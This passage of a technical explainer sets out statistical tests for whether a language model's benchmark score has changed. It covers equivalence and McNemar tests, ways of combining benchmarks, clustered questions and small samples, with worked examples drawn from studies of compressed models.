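McDaid and colleagues showed how to keep part of the gain without assuming that equality is impossible. If the score lies between the one-sided and two-sided cutoffs, the auditor makes a weaker claim. In the example, a model with 296 or 297 right answers falls short of the 298 needed for "up", but the auditor can still say that it hasn't got worse. The chance of a false claim is at most 5% for any value of θ, to the accuracy of the normal approximation.

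### Showing that a score has not moved

Neither an "undecided" result nor a large p-value means that scores are unchanged. Reporting non-significant results as "no difference" is one of the most widespread misreadings in science, according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026).

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible. Singh also reanalysed 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In roughly 70% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones, the data could neither show a difference nor rule out one as large as two points.

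An equivalence test swaps the usual hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that θ has moved by at least some margin m, and the alternative is that it has moved by less. Rejecting the null hypothesis is then evidence that any change in the score is smaller than m. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, advises setting m at the smallest effect that anyone would care about.

For this problem a UMP test does exist in one-parameter exponential families. It declares equivalence when the number of right answers lies between two cutoffs,

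$$c_1 < x < c_2,$$

and the tester chooses them so that the probability of declaring equivalence is exactly α both at p₀ − m and at p₀ + m.

Unlike in the earlier problem, all the alternatives now lie between two boundaries, so a score in the middle favours every one of them. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) explains that the best test for any particular value inside the margin compares that value's likelihood with a weighted mixture of the likelihoods at the two boundaries. This ratio is highest in the middle and falls on both sides, so the test accepts an interval of scores as evidence of equivalence. The weights depend on the value chosen, but the interval doesn't, because the two size conditions involve only the boundaries.

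Romano (2005), in *Optimal testing of equivalence hypotheses*, gives the version for normal data. If σ is the standard error, the tester declares equivalence when the score is within C of the baseline, where C solves

$$\Phi\left(\frac{C-m}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-C-m}{\sigma}\right) = \alpha$$

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

In the 400-question example with a margin of three points, C is about a third of a point, so the auditor can declare equivalence only if the model gets 279, 280 or 281 answers right. A model that hasn't changed will pass about 12% of the time.

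To raise the power to 80%, the auditor needs about 2,000 questions. The score must land at least 1.645 standard errors inside each boundary, and the remaining range must be about 2.56 standard errors wide to contain an unchanged model's score 80% of the time. The six points between the boundaries must therefore span about 5.85 standard errors, which makes each standard error about one point. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. If the model has actually gained one point, which is well within the margin, the auditor needs more than 3,000 questions for the same power.

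Most people use a simpler method, two one-sided tests (TOST). The tester declares equivalence if one test rejects the hypothesis that θ has fallen by m or more and the other rejects the hypothesis that θ has risen by m or more. Each test can use the full 5% level because the two hypotheses can't both be true. With 2,000 questions, TOST is almost identical to the UMP test. With 400, it can never declare equivalence, because no score is 1.645 standard errors inside both boundaries. *Efficient model-based Bioequivalence Testing* (2020) likewise finds that the UMP test's advantage is negligible for precise data and large for noisy data. But if a test passes an unchanged model only 12% of the time, the auditor needs more questions rather than a better test.

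Planning formulas can understate how many questions a test needs. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within two points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, typically takes 2,164 questions when both models answer the same ones. This sample size is meant to give 80% power when the models are truly equal, but it gives only about 60%, because the formula allows a 20% chance of failure at each boundary. Reaching 80% takes about 3,000 questions.

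The choice of margin matters as much as the choice of test. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of ten points, in line with the width of its difficulty bands. All 12 models tested were equivalent in the two languages by that standard, although another test detected a difference of up to 4.8 points for four of them. Both results can hold because a difference can be real and still smaller than the margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used five points to compare its eight top-scoring models because the next group was 30 to 48 points behind. Either margin would be far too loose for a safety evaluator who worries about a three-point jump.

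If the tester swaps the hypotheses back but keeps the margin, so that the null hypothesis is "θ has moved by no more than three points", the alternatives again lie on both sides and no UMP test exists. Hult shows that there is still a UMP unbiased test. With 400 questions, it rejects the null hypothesis when the observed score is below about 0.631 or above about 0.767. This form suits an auditor who wants to be alerted only to large changes.

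Someone who cares about only one direction can run a non-inferiority test. For example, a developer that has compressed a model might want to show that its score hasn't dropped by three points or more. The null hypothesis is that θ is 0.67 or lower, so this is an ordinary one-sided problem with a lower baseline, and the one-sided test is UMP. With 400 questions, the compressed model has to score at least 0.71 to pass, which is slightly better than the original. If it is exactly as good as the original, it will pass only about 35% of the time. The developer needs about 1,500 questions for an 80% chance of passing, compared with 2,000 for full equivalence.

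## Which test is best when both the old and the new score are estimates?

The auditor in the 400-question example knew that the old model answered exactly 70% of the pool correctly. Auditors rarely know the old model's exact accuracy. They usually estimate it from a limited number of questions, so luck affects the old score as well as the new one.

Shifts are harder to detect when both scores are estimates. With a known baseline, an auditor needs about 3,200 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 72%. If the baseline is a score from a separate sample of questions, the auditor needs about 6,400 questions in each round. But if both versions answer the same questions and 10% of the answers change between right and wrong, about 1,500 questions are enough. The best test is different for each of these two designs, but both tests are based on the same idea.

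### A second unknown

"Nothing has changed" now means that the old and new versions have the same θ, whatever it is. This shared θ is a nuisance parameter, an unknown that affects the probabilities of the results but isn't what the tester wants to learn. A fixed cutoff for the new score won't work, because its false-alarm rate depends on θ. With 400 questions, a cutoff of 0.738 gives 5% false alarms if both versions have a θ of 0.70, but almost 100% if both have a θ of 0.80.

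The solution is to condition on the total number of right answers in both rounds, which means keeping the false-alarm rate at α for each possible total. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right in March and 730 of 1,000 different questions right in April, for a total of 1,430. If nothing has changed, all 2,000 answers had the same chance of being right, so every way of distributing the 1,430 right answers among the 2,000 questions is equally likely. The number of right answers in April therefore has a known distribution that does not depend on θ.

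With the total fixed at t, only one unknown remains. It is the odds ratio ρ, the odds of a right answer in the new round divided by the odds in the old one. If the rounds have m and n questions, the probability of y right answers in the new round is proportional to

$$\binom{m}{t-y}\binom{n}{y}\,\rho^{\,y}$$

Each extra right answer in the new round multiplies the likelihood ratio by ρ, so the ratio is monotone. For each total, the UMP test therefore signals a jump when y is large.

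Lehmann and Romano, in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, prove that this is the best unbiased test even when the total is free to vary. The proof has three steps:

1. Power changes smoothly with θ, so an unbiased test must reject with probability exactly α at every common value of θ.
2. For any such test, let f(t) be the amount by which its rejection rate exceeds α when the total is t. The average of f(t) over all totals must be zero for every θ. That average is a polynomial in θ/(1 − θ), multiplied by a positive factor, and a polynomial that is zero everywhere has only zero coefficients. So f(t) is zero for every total.
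3. The overall power is an average of the powers at the separate totals, so a test that is best at every total is best overall.

Hult gives the same argument for exponential families with any number of nuisance parameters.

The restriction to unbiased tests matters, as a small example shows. Suppose the auditor asks one question in each round and accepts a size of 25%. One test reports a jump whenever the old version fails and the new one succeeds. If both versions have the same θ, this happens with probability θ(1 − θ), which never exceeds 25%. Against a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, this test has 81% power, while the best unbiased test has only 45%. A UMP test would have to be unbiased and also reach 81%, so none exists. Against a rise from 0.01 to 0.02, however, the first test has only 2% power.

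### Different questions in each round

Fisher's exact test is this conditional test with ρ = 1 as the null hypothesis. In the example, the p-value is about 7.5%, the probability that at least 730 of the 1,430 right answers fall in April's half.

Exact optimality requires a random draw in borderline cases. Testers again leave it out, and Lehmann and Romano warn that the true size is then often considerably smaller than α, with a substantial loss of power. Suppose each round has 30 questions, and 30 of the 60 answers are right. The auditor can announce a jump if the score rises from 11 to 19, but not if it rises from 12 to 18, so the false-alarm rate is 3.5% instead of 5%. With 1,000 questions in each round, the loss is small.

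If the auditor can ask only a fixed number of questions over both rounds, splitting them equally gives the most power in large samples, according to Lehmann and Romano.

A different mix of subjects can also make an unchanged model look better. Suppose the model gets 80% of questions right in an easy subject and 30% in a hard one. With 800 easy and 200 hard questions it scores 70%, and with 860 easy and 140 hard ones it scores 73%. The auditor can prevent this by conditioning on each subject's total number of right answers across both rounds, then adding up the new round's right answers over all subjects. Lehmann and Romano prove that the test based on this sum is UMP unbiased if the odds ratio is the same in every subject.

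Some evaluations produce continuous marks, such as a grade from 0 to 100 for each essay. There are then two nuisance parameters, the common average and the spread of the marks. If x̄ and ȳ are the old and new averages and s is the standard deviation estimated from both rounds together, the t-test uses

$$t = \frac{\bar{y}-\bar{x}}{s\sqrt{1/m+1/n}}$$

and compares it with Student's t-distribution, a slightly wider relative of the normal curve. This test is UMP unbiased if the marks are normally distributed with the same spread in both rounds. Having to estimate the spread costs surprisingly little. For the version with a single round and a known baseline, Lehmann and Romano put the cost at one to three extra observations at typical sizes, unless the sample is very small. An auditor who assumes a spread and gets it wrong may have a size far above α.

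New versions of a model may well have a different spread of scores from old ones, and then the theory no longer supplies a best test. As Aaberge (1998) explains in *UMP Unbiased Tests for Multiparameter Testing Problems with Restricted Alternatives*, the theory needs a null hypothesis that is a linear condition on the natural parameters of the exponential family. For normal data, these are the mean divided by the variance, and −1 divided by twice the variance. When the variances are unequal, "the means are equal" becomes an equation between two ratios of these parameters, which isn't linear. Most people use Welch's approximate t-test instead.

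### The same questions in both rounds

Now suppose that an old and a new version answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 450 | 60 lost |
| **Old version wrong** | 40 gained | 450 |

The score has fallen from 51% to 49%, and the whole fall comes from the 100 flips.

Let P(lost) and P(gained) be the chances that a question drawn from the pool flips in each direction. The old θ minus the new θ equals P(lost) − P(gained), so θ is unchanged exactly when the two chances are equal. The nuisance parameters are the chances of the other two outcomes, and the auditor removes them by conditioning on how many questions both versions got right and how many both got wrong. That also fixes the number of flips. Given b losses and c gains, b then has a binomial distribution with b + c trials and success probability

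$$q = \frac{P(\text{lost})}{P(\text{lost})+P(\text{gained})},$$

which is one half if nothing has changed. The one-sided p-value for a drop is the chance of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin:

$$\text{p-value} = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

This is the exact McNemar test, named after Quinn McNemar, who published an approximate form of it in 1947. For 60 losses and 40 gains, the p-value is 0.028.

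If the auditor treats 51% and 49% as scores from separate draws, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points and the p-value is about 0.19. The correct standard error is 1 point, because both versions answered the same easy and hard questions.

The one-sided McNemar test is uniformly most powerful (UMP) unbiased, which means that no other unbiased test using the two versions' marks on these questions has more power against any true drop, however many answers flip. This holds only if the auditor drew the questions independently, so it can fail when the questions come in related groups. Oosterhoff (1966) notes in *A monotonicity property of the test for symmetry in a 2x2 table* that exact optimality again requires a random draw at the cutoff. With 100 flips, the ordinary version, which omits this draw, rejects at 59 or more losses and has a size of 4.4%.

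Oosterhoff cites a proof that leaving ties out never gives less power than dividing them equally between the two sides. In the example, dividing the 900 tied questions equally, as one old proposal suggests, would give 510 against 490, with a p-value of about 0.27 if the auditor treats them as 1,000 coin tosses.

An auditor could also mistakenly apply Fisher's exact test to the table above, which looks like the tables that test is meant for. The test would check whether the two versions tend to succeed on the same questions. They nearly always do, so the p-value would be tiny even if θ hadn't changed.

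If the auditor had no direction in mind beforehand, the two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided one, or 0.057, just above the 5% level. *How to calculate the McNemar mid-p test* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake) describes a less strict alternative that counts only half the probability of the observed result, which lowers the two-sided p-value to 0.046. This recovers some of the power lost because the counts are whole numbers, but the test's size is no longer certain to stay at or below 5%. The auditor has to choose between this version and the stricter one before seeing the data.

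### More flips, less power

The power of the McNemar test depends on the size of the drop, δ, the number of questions, N, and the share of questions that flip, f. Kübler and colleagues give the large-sample formula

$$\text{power} \approx 1-\Phi\!\left(z_\alpha-\delta\sqrt{N/f}\right),$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a one-sided test of size 5%. In the example, with a true drop of two points and 10% flips, the term after the minus sign is 2, so the power is about 64%.

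More flips mean less power against the same drop. This may seem odd when the test uses nothing but flips. A larger number of flips does make the test better at detecting a given imbalance, such as 60 losses for every 40 gains. But if the net drop stays at two points, extra flips have to be split evenly between losses and gains, and they add only noise. Oosterhoff proves that with an exact size, power falls steadily as flips increase, except in trivially small samples. His figures for 1,000 questions and a two-point drop are:

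| Questions that flip | Power, with a random draw at the cutoff | Power, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 87% |
| 10% | 64% | 60% |
| 20% | 41% | 38% |
| 50% | 23% | 21% |
| 100% | 16% | 15% |

Two unrelated models that each score 50% would disagree on about half the questions, so the auditor gains nothing by giving them the same ones.

An auditor therefore has to estimate the flip rate before calculating how many questions a test needs. To detect a drop of 0.2 points 95% of the time, the formula gives about 108,000 questions if 4% flip and about 271,000 if 10% flip. Running the old version twice gives a rough lower limit for the rate.

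Based on the same formula, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip. If an auditor could remove only questions on which both versions agree, the changes in N and f would leave the power exactly the same, and the auditor would have fewer questions to run.

They tried this on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 questions. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining 6,807 questions accounted for 86% of the flips caused by one kind of compression and 89% of those caused by another. The test therefore needed more than 40% fewer questions but lost a little power.

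This suits developers checking for slight damage. It could badly mislead a safety evaluator looking for a jump, because a new ability would show most clearly on the questions that the old model always fails. The trimmed score also no longer estimates θ for the original pool.

### Twenty-five thousand questions

Kübler and colleagues applied the test to versions of four language models: Llama 3.1 8B in two forms, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1. They used six benchmarks with a total of 25,282 questions, covering general reasoning, graduate-level science, instruction-following, competition mathematics, professional knowledge and multi-step stories. They left out mathematics for the 70B model, leaving 20,282 questions, because a formatting problem had pushed even the original model's score close to zero.

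They first tested changes that shouldn't matter by rerunning the 8B model in four ways: with the same command, with different serving software, on one processor instead of eight, and on older hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers flipped. In the rerun with the same command, 328 of the 331 flips were in mathematics. The test flagged none of the four reruns.

They then compared 13 compressed versions with their originals. The table gives some of the results, with p-values for three ways of combining the benchmarks.

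| Version | Flips | Drop in points | Pooled | Largest drop | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, plain rerun | 1.3% | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 8B, all 8-bit (FP8) | 8.7% | −0.04 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights only | 4.5% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 8B, 8-bit attention | 9.0% | 0.79 | 0.000017 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 70B, 8-bit attention | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
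| Mistral, 4-bit weights | 10.6% | 0.87 | 0.000013 | 0.008 | 0.00003 |

The evidence for the 0.79-point drop is very strong. The compressed model got 1,241 questions wrong that the original got right, and 1,042 right that the original got wrong. Treating the two scores as independent would have given a p-value of about 0.04, roughly 2,000 times the value from the paired test. An earlier rule of thumb treats drops of up to two points as negligible, so it would have missed this one. Another earlier rule treats 5% of answers flipping between right and wrong as a sign of damage. It would have flagged the FP8 version, even though that version gained slightly more correct answers than it lost.

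The 0.29-point drop in the 70B model is less certain. If none of the 13 compressed versions was worse than its original, and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 28% chance of at least one pooled p-value this small. The paper is right that such a test can detect drops of 0.3 points with 20,000 questions, but this particular detection could easily be luck.

Five of the 13 versions passed all three tests, including FP8 versions of the 8B, 70B and Mistral models. The FP8 70B version came close to failing, with p-values of 0.06 on two tests. At the other extreme, the 70B model with 4-bit weights lost 39 points. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the serving software, because a spot check with other software found a much smaller loss.

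For benchmarks that give graded marks instead of marking answers right or wrong, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. The tester records the difference between the two versions' marks on each question, then gives each difference a random plus or minus sign and averages them. The tester repeats the random signing 100,000 times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the real one. On a test of truthful answers, a 4-bit version's average mark fell from 59.2 to 55.3, and the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.00001. Reducing each mark to pass or fail gave a p-value of 0.042, because it discarded most of the information.

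The same method handles repeated runs if the tester first averages the runs for each question. If the tester instead ran a nearly deterministic model ten times and counted each run as a new set of questions, the flips would multiply by ten and the p-value would shrink sharply, even though the extra runs added almost no information. Kübler and colleagues averaged 24 runs per question for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The test detected a seven-point loss when they limited the length of text the model could work with, but no loss from a plain rerun.

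### Several benchmarks, one verdict

A model may get worse at everything or only at mathematics, and no single way of combining benchmarks is best for both.

**The pooled test** adds up the losses and gains from all benchmarks and applies the McNemar test once. If the share of flips that are losses is the same on every benchmark, the total number of losses contains all the relevant information, and the pooled test is the most powerful unbiased test. It gives every question the same weight, so large benchmarks dominate. In the 0.79-point drop, 187 of the 199 net losses came from mathematics and MMLU-Pro, and the smallest benchmarks contributed almost none.

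**The largest-drop test** computes (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and takes the highest value. The highest of several values will often be large by chance, so the tester replaces every flip with a simulated fair coin toss, many times over, and checks how often the highest simulated value is at least as large as the observed one.

**Fisher's method**, which is unrelated to Fisher's exact test above, combines the separate p-values from each benchmark into one result. It adds up their logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. If nothing has changed, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark. Several moderately low p-values can make the combined result significant, and so can a single very low one.

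To see how much the choice matters, take ten benchmarks of 5,000 questions each, with 10% flips and a size of 5%. The normal approximation gives these powers:

| | All ten drop by 0.4 points | One drops by 1.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled test | 88% | 30% |
| Largest-drop test | 38% | 85% |

Kübler and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, and Fisher's method ranked between the other two in both situations.

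There is also a deeper reason why no test is best. Suppose the null hypothesis is that neither of two benchmark scores has fallen, and the alternative is that at least one has. Lehmann and Romano give as an exercise the proof that, for exponential families, the only unbiased test of this hypothesis ignores the data and rejects at random with probability α. An unbiased test must reject with probability exactly α when the first score is unchanged and the second has risen by any amount. Power curves in these families are so smooth that the rejection rate must then stay at α when the second score has fallen, and a similar argument covers the remaining cases. Any useful test of this hypothesis is therefore biased, and the auditor has to decide which kinds of drop matter most.

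Kübler and colleagues suggest running all three tests and flagging a model if any of them rejects. If each test has a false alarm rate of α, the combined rate is at most 3α. At α = 5% that limit is 15%, although the actual rate in their simulations was usually lower because the three tests tend to reject on the same data. An auditor who wants a firm 5% limit can run each test at 1.67%.

Under that stricter limit, the 70B model with 8-bit attention now passes, because its lowest p-value is 0.025. More surprisingly, the 8B model with 8-bit weights still fails, with p-values of 0.014 and 0.013, even though its overall score fell by only 0.11 points and it isn't described as degraded in the paper's discussion. Most of the signal came from the graduate-level science questions, where it lost 17 and gained 4. The failure may reflect a small loss on those questions that the pooled test diluted, or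 it may be one of the false alarms to expect when an auditor tests many versions on many benchmarks. Rerunning the test on new science questions would help settle which.

Another practical advantage of the pooled test is that its result doesn't depend on whether the auditor counts physics and law as two benchmarks or as parts of one. The other two tests' results do, so an auditor who uses them must choose the grouping in advance.

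### Gains and losses that cancel

All these tests check for a net change, or at least for more losses than gains on some benchmark, so they can miss large changes in a model that cause neither.

*Beyond the Mean*, by the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli (April 2026), compared two pairs of small models on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times, giving a share of right answers for each question. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5.

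Cacioli tested each question for change with an index from clinical psychology, which therapists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. The index divides the change by its standard error, and a result beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as reliable. The newer of the two Qwen models did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. The whole gain in the overall score came from that difference of 52 questions.

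Some of these changes are probably noise. The study used one standard error for every question in a pair, which is too small for questions that a model gets right about half the time. Even if nothing had changed on such a question, two sets of ten answers would differ by two or more right answers about half the time, and the index would count that difference as reliable. But among the Qwen questions that the index counted, the median change was nine answers out of ten, which luck can hardly explain.

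Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, and the number of losses for Qwen was within the range that shuffling produced. Swapping a question's two sets of answers turns a gain into a loss of the same size, so this check can only show whether gains outnumber losses, and its result isn't evidence that the losses were noise.

The changes also differed by subject. Llama 3.1 improved in law, psychology and economics but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 improved in physics and got worse in law. A law firm that upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its higher overall score would have switched to a model worse at law questions. A separate McNemar test for each subject, or the largest-drop test across all four, is better suited to detecting such a loss than a test of the overall score.

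Single runs are a poor guide to which questions have changed. For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared the index with the results of running each model once with the randomness switched off. About 25% of the questions that flipped in the single runs showed no reliable change over ten answers, and 42% of the questions with a reliable change hadn't flipped. The McNemar test can tolerate this, because random flips are as likely to be gains as losses when θ is the same. But a developer who wants to know which questions a model answers worse after an update needs to ask each one several times.

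## Which assumptions do real evaluation scores break?

Some broken assumptions matter far more than others. When questions come in related groups, false alarms can be several times as common as the stated 5%. When an auditor uses the wrong standard error for a fixed set of questions, the test may keep false alarms within the stated rate but miss most real gains. When some questions separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do, the only effect is that the total score is no longer the best summary of the answers.

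### Questions that share a passage

Reading tests ask several questions about the same passage, and coding tests take many tasks from the same codebase. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so five questions about one passage carry less information than five about different passages.

Let ρ be the correlation between a model's marks on two questions about the same passage. It is 0 if they are no more alike than marks on unrelated questions, and 1 if the model always gets both right or both wrong. With m questions per passage, the variance of the score grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

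$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the variance is 2.2 times what it would be if the questions were independent, and the standard error is about 1.48 times as large. An auditor who ignores the correlation will underestimate the standard error, so a cutoff meant to be 1.645 standard errors above the baseline will be only 1.11 above it. An unchanged model will exceed that cutoff about 13% of the time instead of 5%.

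The auditor can restore the test's size by raising the cutoff, but this reduces power. If the 400 questions in the earlier example come from 80 passages, the cutoff rises from 0.738 to 0.756, and the power against a true score of 0.76 falls from 85% to about 55%. To recover that power, the auditor needs more passages, because even unlimited questions about the same 80 passages would only reduce the standard error from 3.4 points to 2.8.

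Miller brought this correction to language-model evaluation in 2024. His method estimates the correlation from the marks themselves. If $s_i$ is the mark on question i and $\bar{s}$ is the average mark, then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{passages}}\ \sum_{i \neq j}(s_i-\bar{s})(s_j-\bar{s}),$$

where the inner sum runs over pairs of questions about the same passage. Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three tests. The last column below shows what the uncorrected standard error would do to a one-sided test with a nominal size of 5%.

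| Test | Questions | Groups | Corrected ÷ uncorrected standard error | Real false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 7% |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | 19% |
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 29% |

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect against real results. One data set was GSM-Symbolic, which contains many versions of each school mathematics problem, made by filling a template with new names and numbers. A small mathematics model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so ten versions of one problem gave little more information than one. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained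 the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates, but 51% of the time with ten.

Sharing a code repository matters much less. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, takes its 500 tasks from 12 repositories, and the typical correlation between results on tasks from the same repository was only about 0.037. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

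Corrections like Miller's can fail when there are very few groups. Qiu tried a related method, the cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one, because a single repository holds no information about how repositories differ. Qiu then estimated ρ from earlier results and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% when the score was the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. When the score was the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, coverage was only 76% with ten templates.

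If two versions answer the same questions, the relevant correlation is between the changes in marks from one version to the other. Difficulty that a passage poses to both versions largely cancels out, but an update that helps with one passage may flip several of its answers in the same direction. The McNemar test treats those flips as independent, so it can raise too many false alarms. Miller gives a version of the clustered formula for differences. An auditor can also adapt the permutation test by giving every question about a passage the same random sign. With only four passages, there are 16 possible sets of signs. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/16, or 6.25%, so no result can be significant at the 5% level, however many questions each passage has.

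### The same questions or new ones

Differences in difficulty do no harm when the auditor draws fresh questions at random. But many evaluators use the same questions every time, and the score on a fixed set has a smaller variance. If $p_j$ is the model's chance on question j, the variances of the score are

$$\text{fresh questions: } \frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n} \qquad\quad \text{fixed questions: } \frac{\theta(1-\theta)-\text{Var}(p_j)}{n}$$

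Suppose a model always gets 240 of 400 fixed questions right, always gets 80 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 80. Its average score is 70%. Over repeated runs the standard error is 1.1 points, because the results on 320 questions never change. If each run used a fresh set of 400 questions, the standard error would be 2.3 points.

An auditor who uses 2.3 points for the fixed set has a valid but weak test. Its cutoff is 296 right answers, which an unchanged model would reach less than 0.03% of the time. If an update makes the model reliably solve 12 of the questions it used to fail, the test has about 22% power to detect the change. The correct cutoff for the fixed set is 288, which raises the power to about 84%.

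The opposite mistake makes the test invalid. If the auditor uses the cutoff of 288 on 400 *fresh* questions, an unchanged model will reach it about 21% of the time. Wang finds this mistake in Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents with fewer than 100 tasks. Its error bars reflect only the variation between runs on the same tasks.

The right variance depends on the claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, distinguish "benchmark accuracy", a model's expected score on the questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", its expected score on all similar questions. They compared 22 models on three benchmarks, and NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, says that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A customer whose product depends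 on 400 particular tasks can use the variance for benchmark accuracy, which is smaller, but someone who wants to know whether a model has become better at chemistry needs the variance for generalized accuracy.

Calculating the variance as if the questions were freshly drawn is right for a claim about the wider field only if the benchmark resembles a random draw from that field, and few benchmarks are built that way. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, point out that estimating an average score from a random sample needs no assumption about how the model works. The same isn't true of a claim such as "the model can add any two numbers", because all the errors could lie among the untested questions. A model that fails on one pair of numbers in a million will pass a test of 1,000 random pairs 99.9% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that, for some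 broad classes of models, no practical number of questions can rule out such errors unless the tester knows something about how the model's answers are related.

How much an auditor gains by averaging several answers to each question depends on whether randomness in the answers or the choice of questions adds more variance. Wang measured both for many pairs of models and found that, when two models answer the same questions, randomness in the answers is usually the larger source. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, he gives the difference that two typical models would need for significance at the 5% level:

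| Comparison | One answer per question | Averaged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 11 points | 8 points |
| Question by question | 8 points | 2–4 points |

Miller advises against trying to reduce the variance by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets the same half of the questions right every time. This removes the randomness in its answers but triples the variance from the choice of questions, leaving the total variance unchanged. The auditor can also no longer reduce the variance by averaging repeated answers to each question. If the chances instead run from one third to 1, the same change raises the score from 67% to 75%, which could easily look like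 a jump in capability.

### Very few questions

The normal curve is a good approximation for the average of many independent marks, but many specialised tests are small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, list several, including MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions, and a mathematics contest with 15 problems. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models at every level of accuracy. The usual 95% confidence interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

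The failure is most obvious at a perfect score. The usual formula estimates the standard error from the observed score, so a score of 20 out of 20 has a standard error of zero, and the test would seem to rule out even a baseline of 99%. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 90% gets 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time.

Better methods are easy to use. For 20 right out of 20, they give these 95% intervals:

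| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Usual normal formula | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson interval | 83.9% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian interval, uniform prior | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The Wilson interval also relies on the normal curve, but it calculates the standard error separately for each candidate value of the true accuracy. The exact interval uses the binomial distribution and is often wider than necessary. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the answers. It can also give the probability that one model is better than another, which a p-value can't.

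Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model, and Bayesian intervals for most harder cases. In their main simulations, they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, so its intervals have the right coverage on average almost by construction. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the method generally still did at least as well as the normal-approximation formula. But these results are averages over many possible accuracies, and an auditor who promises a false-alarm rate of at most 5% needs that limit to hold at the actual baseline accuracy.

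Exact tests, such as the binomial test against a known baseline, Fisher's exact test and the exact McNemar test, have a false positive rate of at most α with any number of independent questions. A small sample only reduces their power. An auditor with 20 questions should therefore use an exact test and accept that it will miss most moderate shifts.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

If a fixed set mixes easy and hard questions, the proof that the total score gives the best test no longer applies directly, because that proof assumed one success probability for every question. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and personality tests, shows when the conclusion survives. It places a test-taker's ability and the questions' difficulties on one scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a test-taker with ability a answers a question of difficulty $b_j$ correctly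 with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{e^{a-b_j}}{1+e^{a-b_j}}$$

If the answers are independent once ability is known, multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of any pattern of right and wrong answers. Adding up the patterns with s right answers gives

$$P_a(s) = \frac{e^{as}\,G(s)}{D(a)},$$

where G(s) depends only on the difficulties and D(a) doesn't depend on the answers. For a higher ability a₁ and a baseline ability a₀, the likelihood ratio is therefore

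$$\frac{P_{a_1}(s)}{P_{a_0}(s)} = e^{(a_1-a_0)s}\,\frac{D(a_0)}{D(a_1)}$$

Each extra right answer multiplies the likelihood ratio by the same factor, whether the question was easy or hard. The ratio is therefore monotone in the total number of right answers, so the one-sided test based on that total is still uniformly most powerful. Only the cutoff changes, because it depends on the difficulties.

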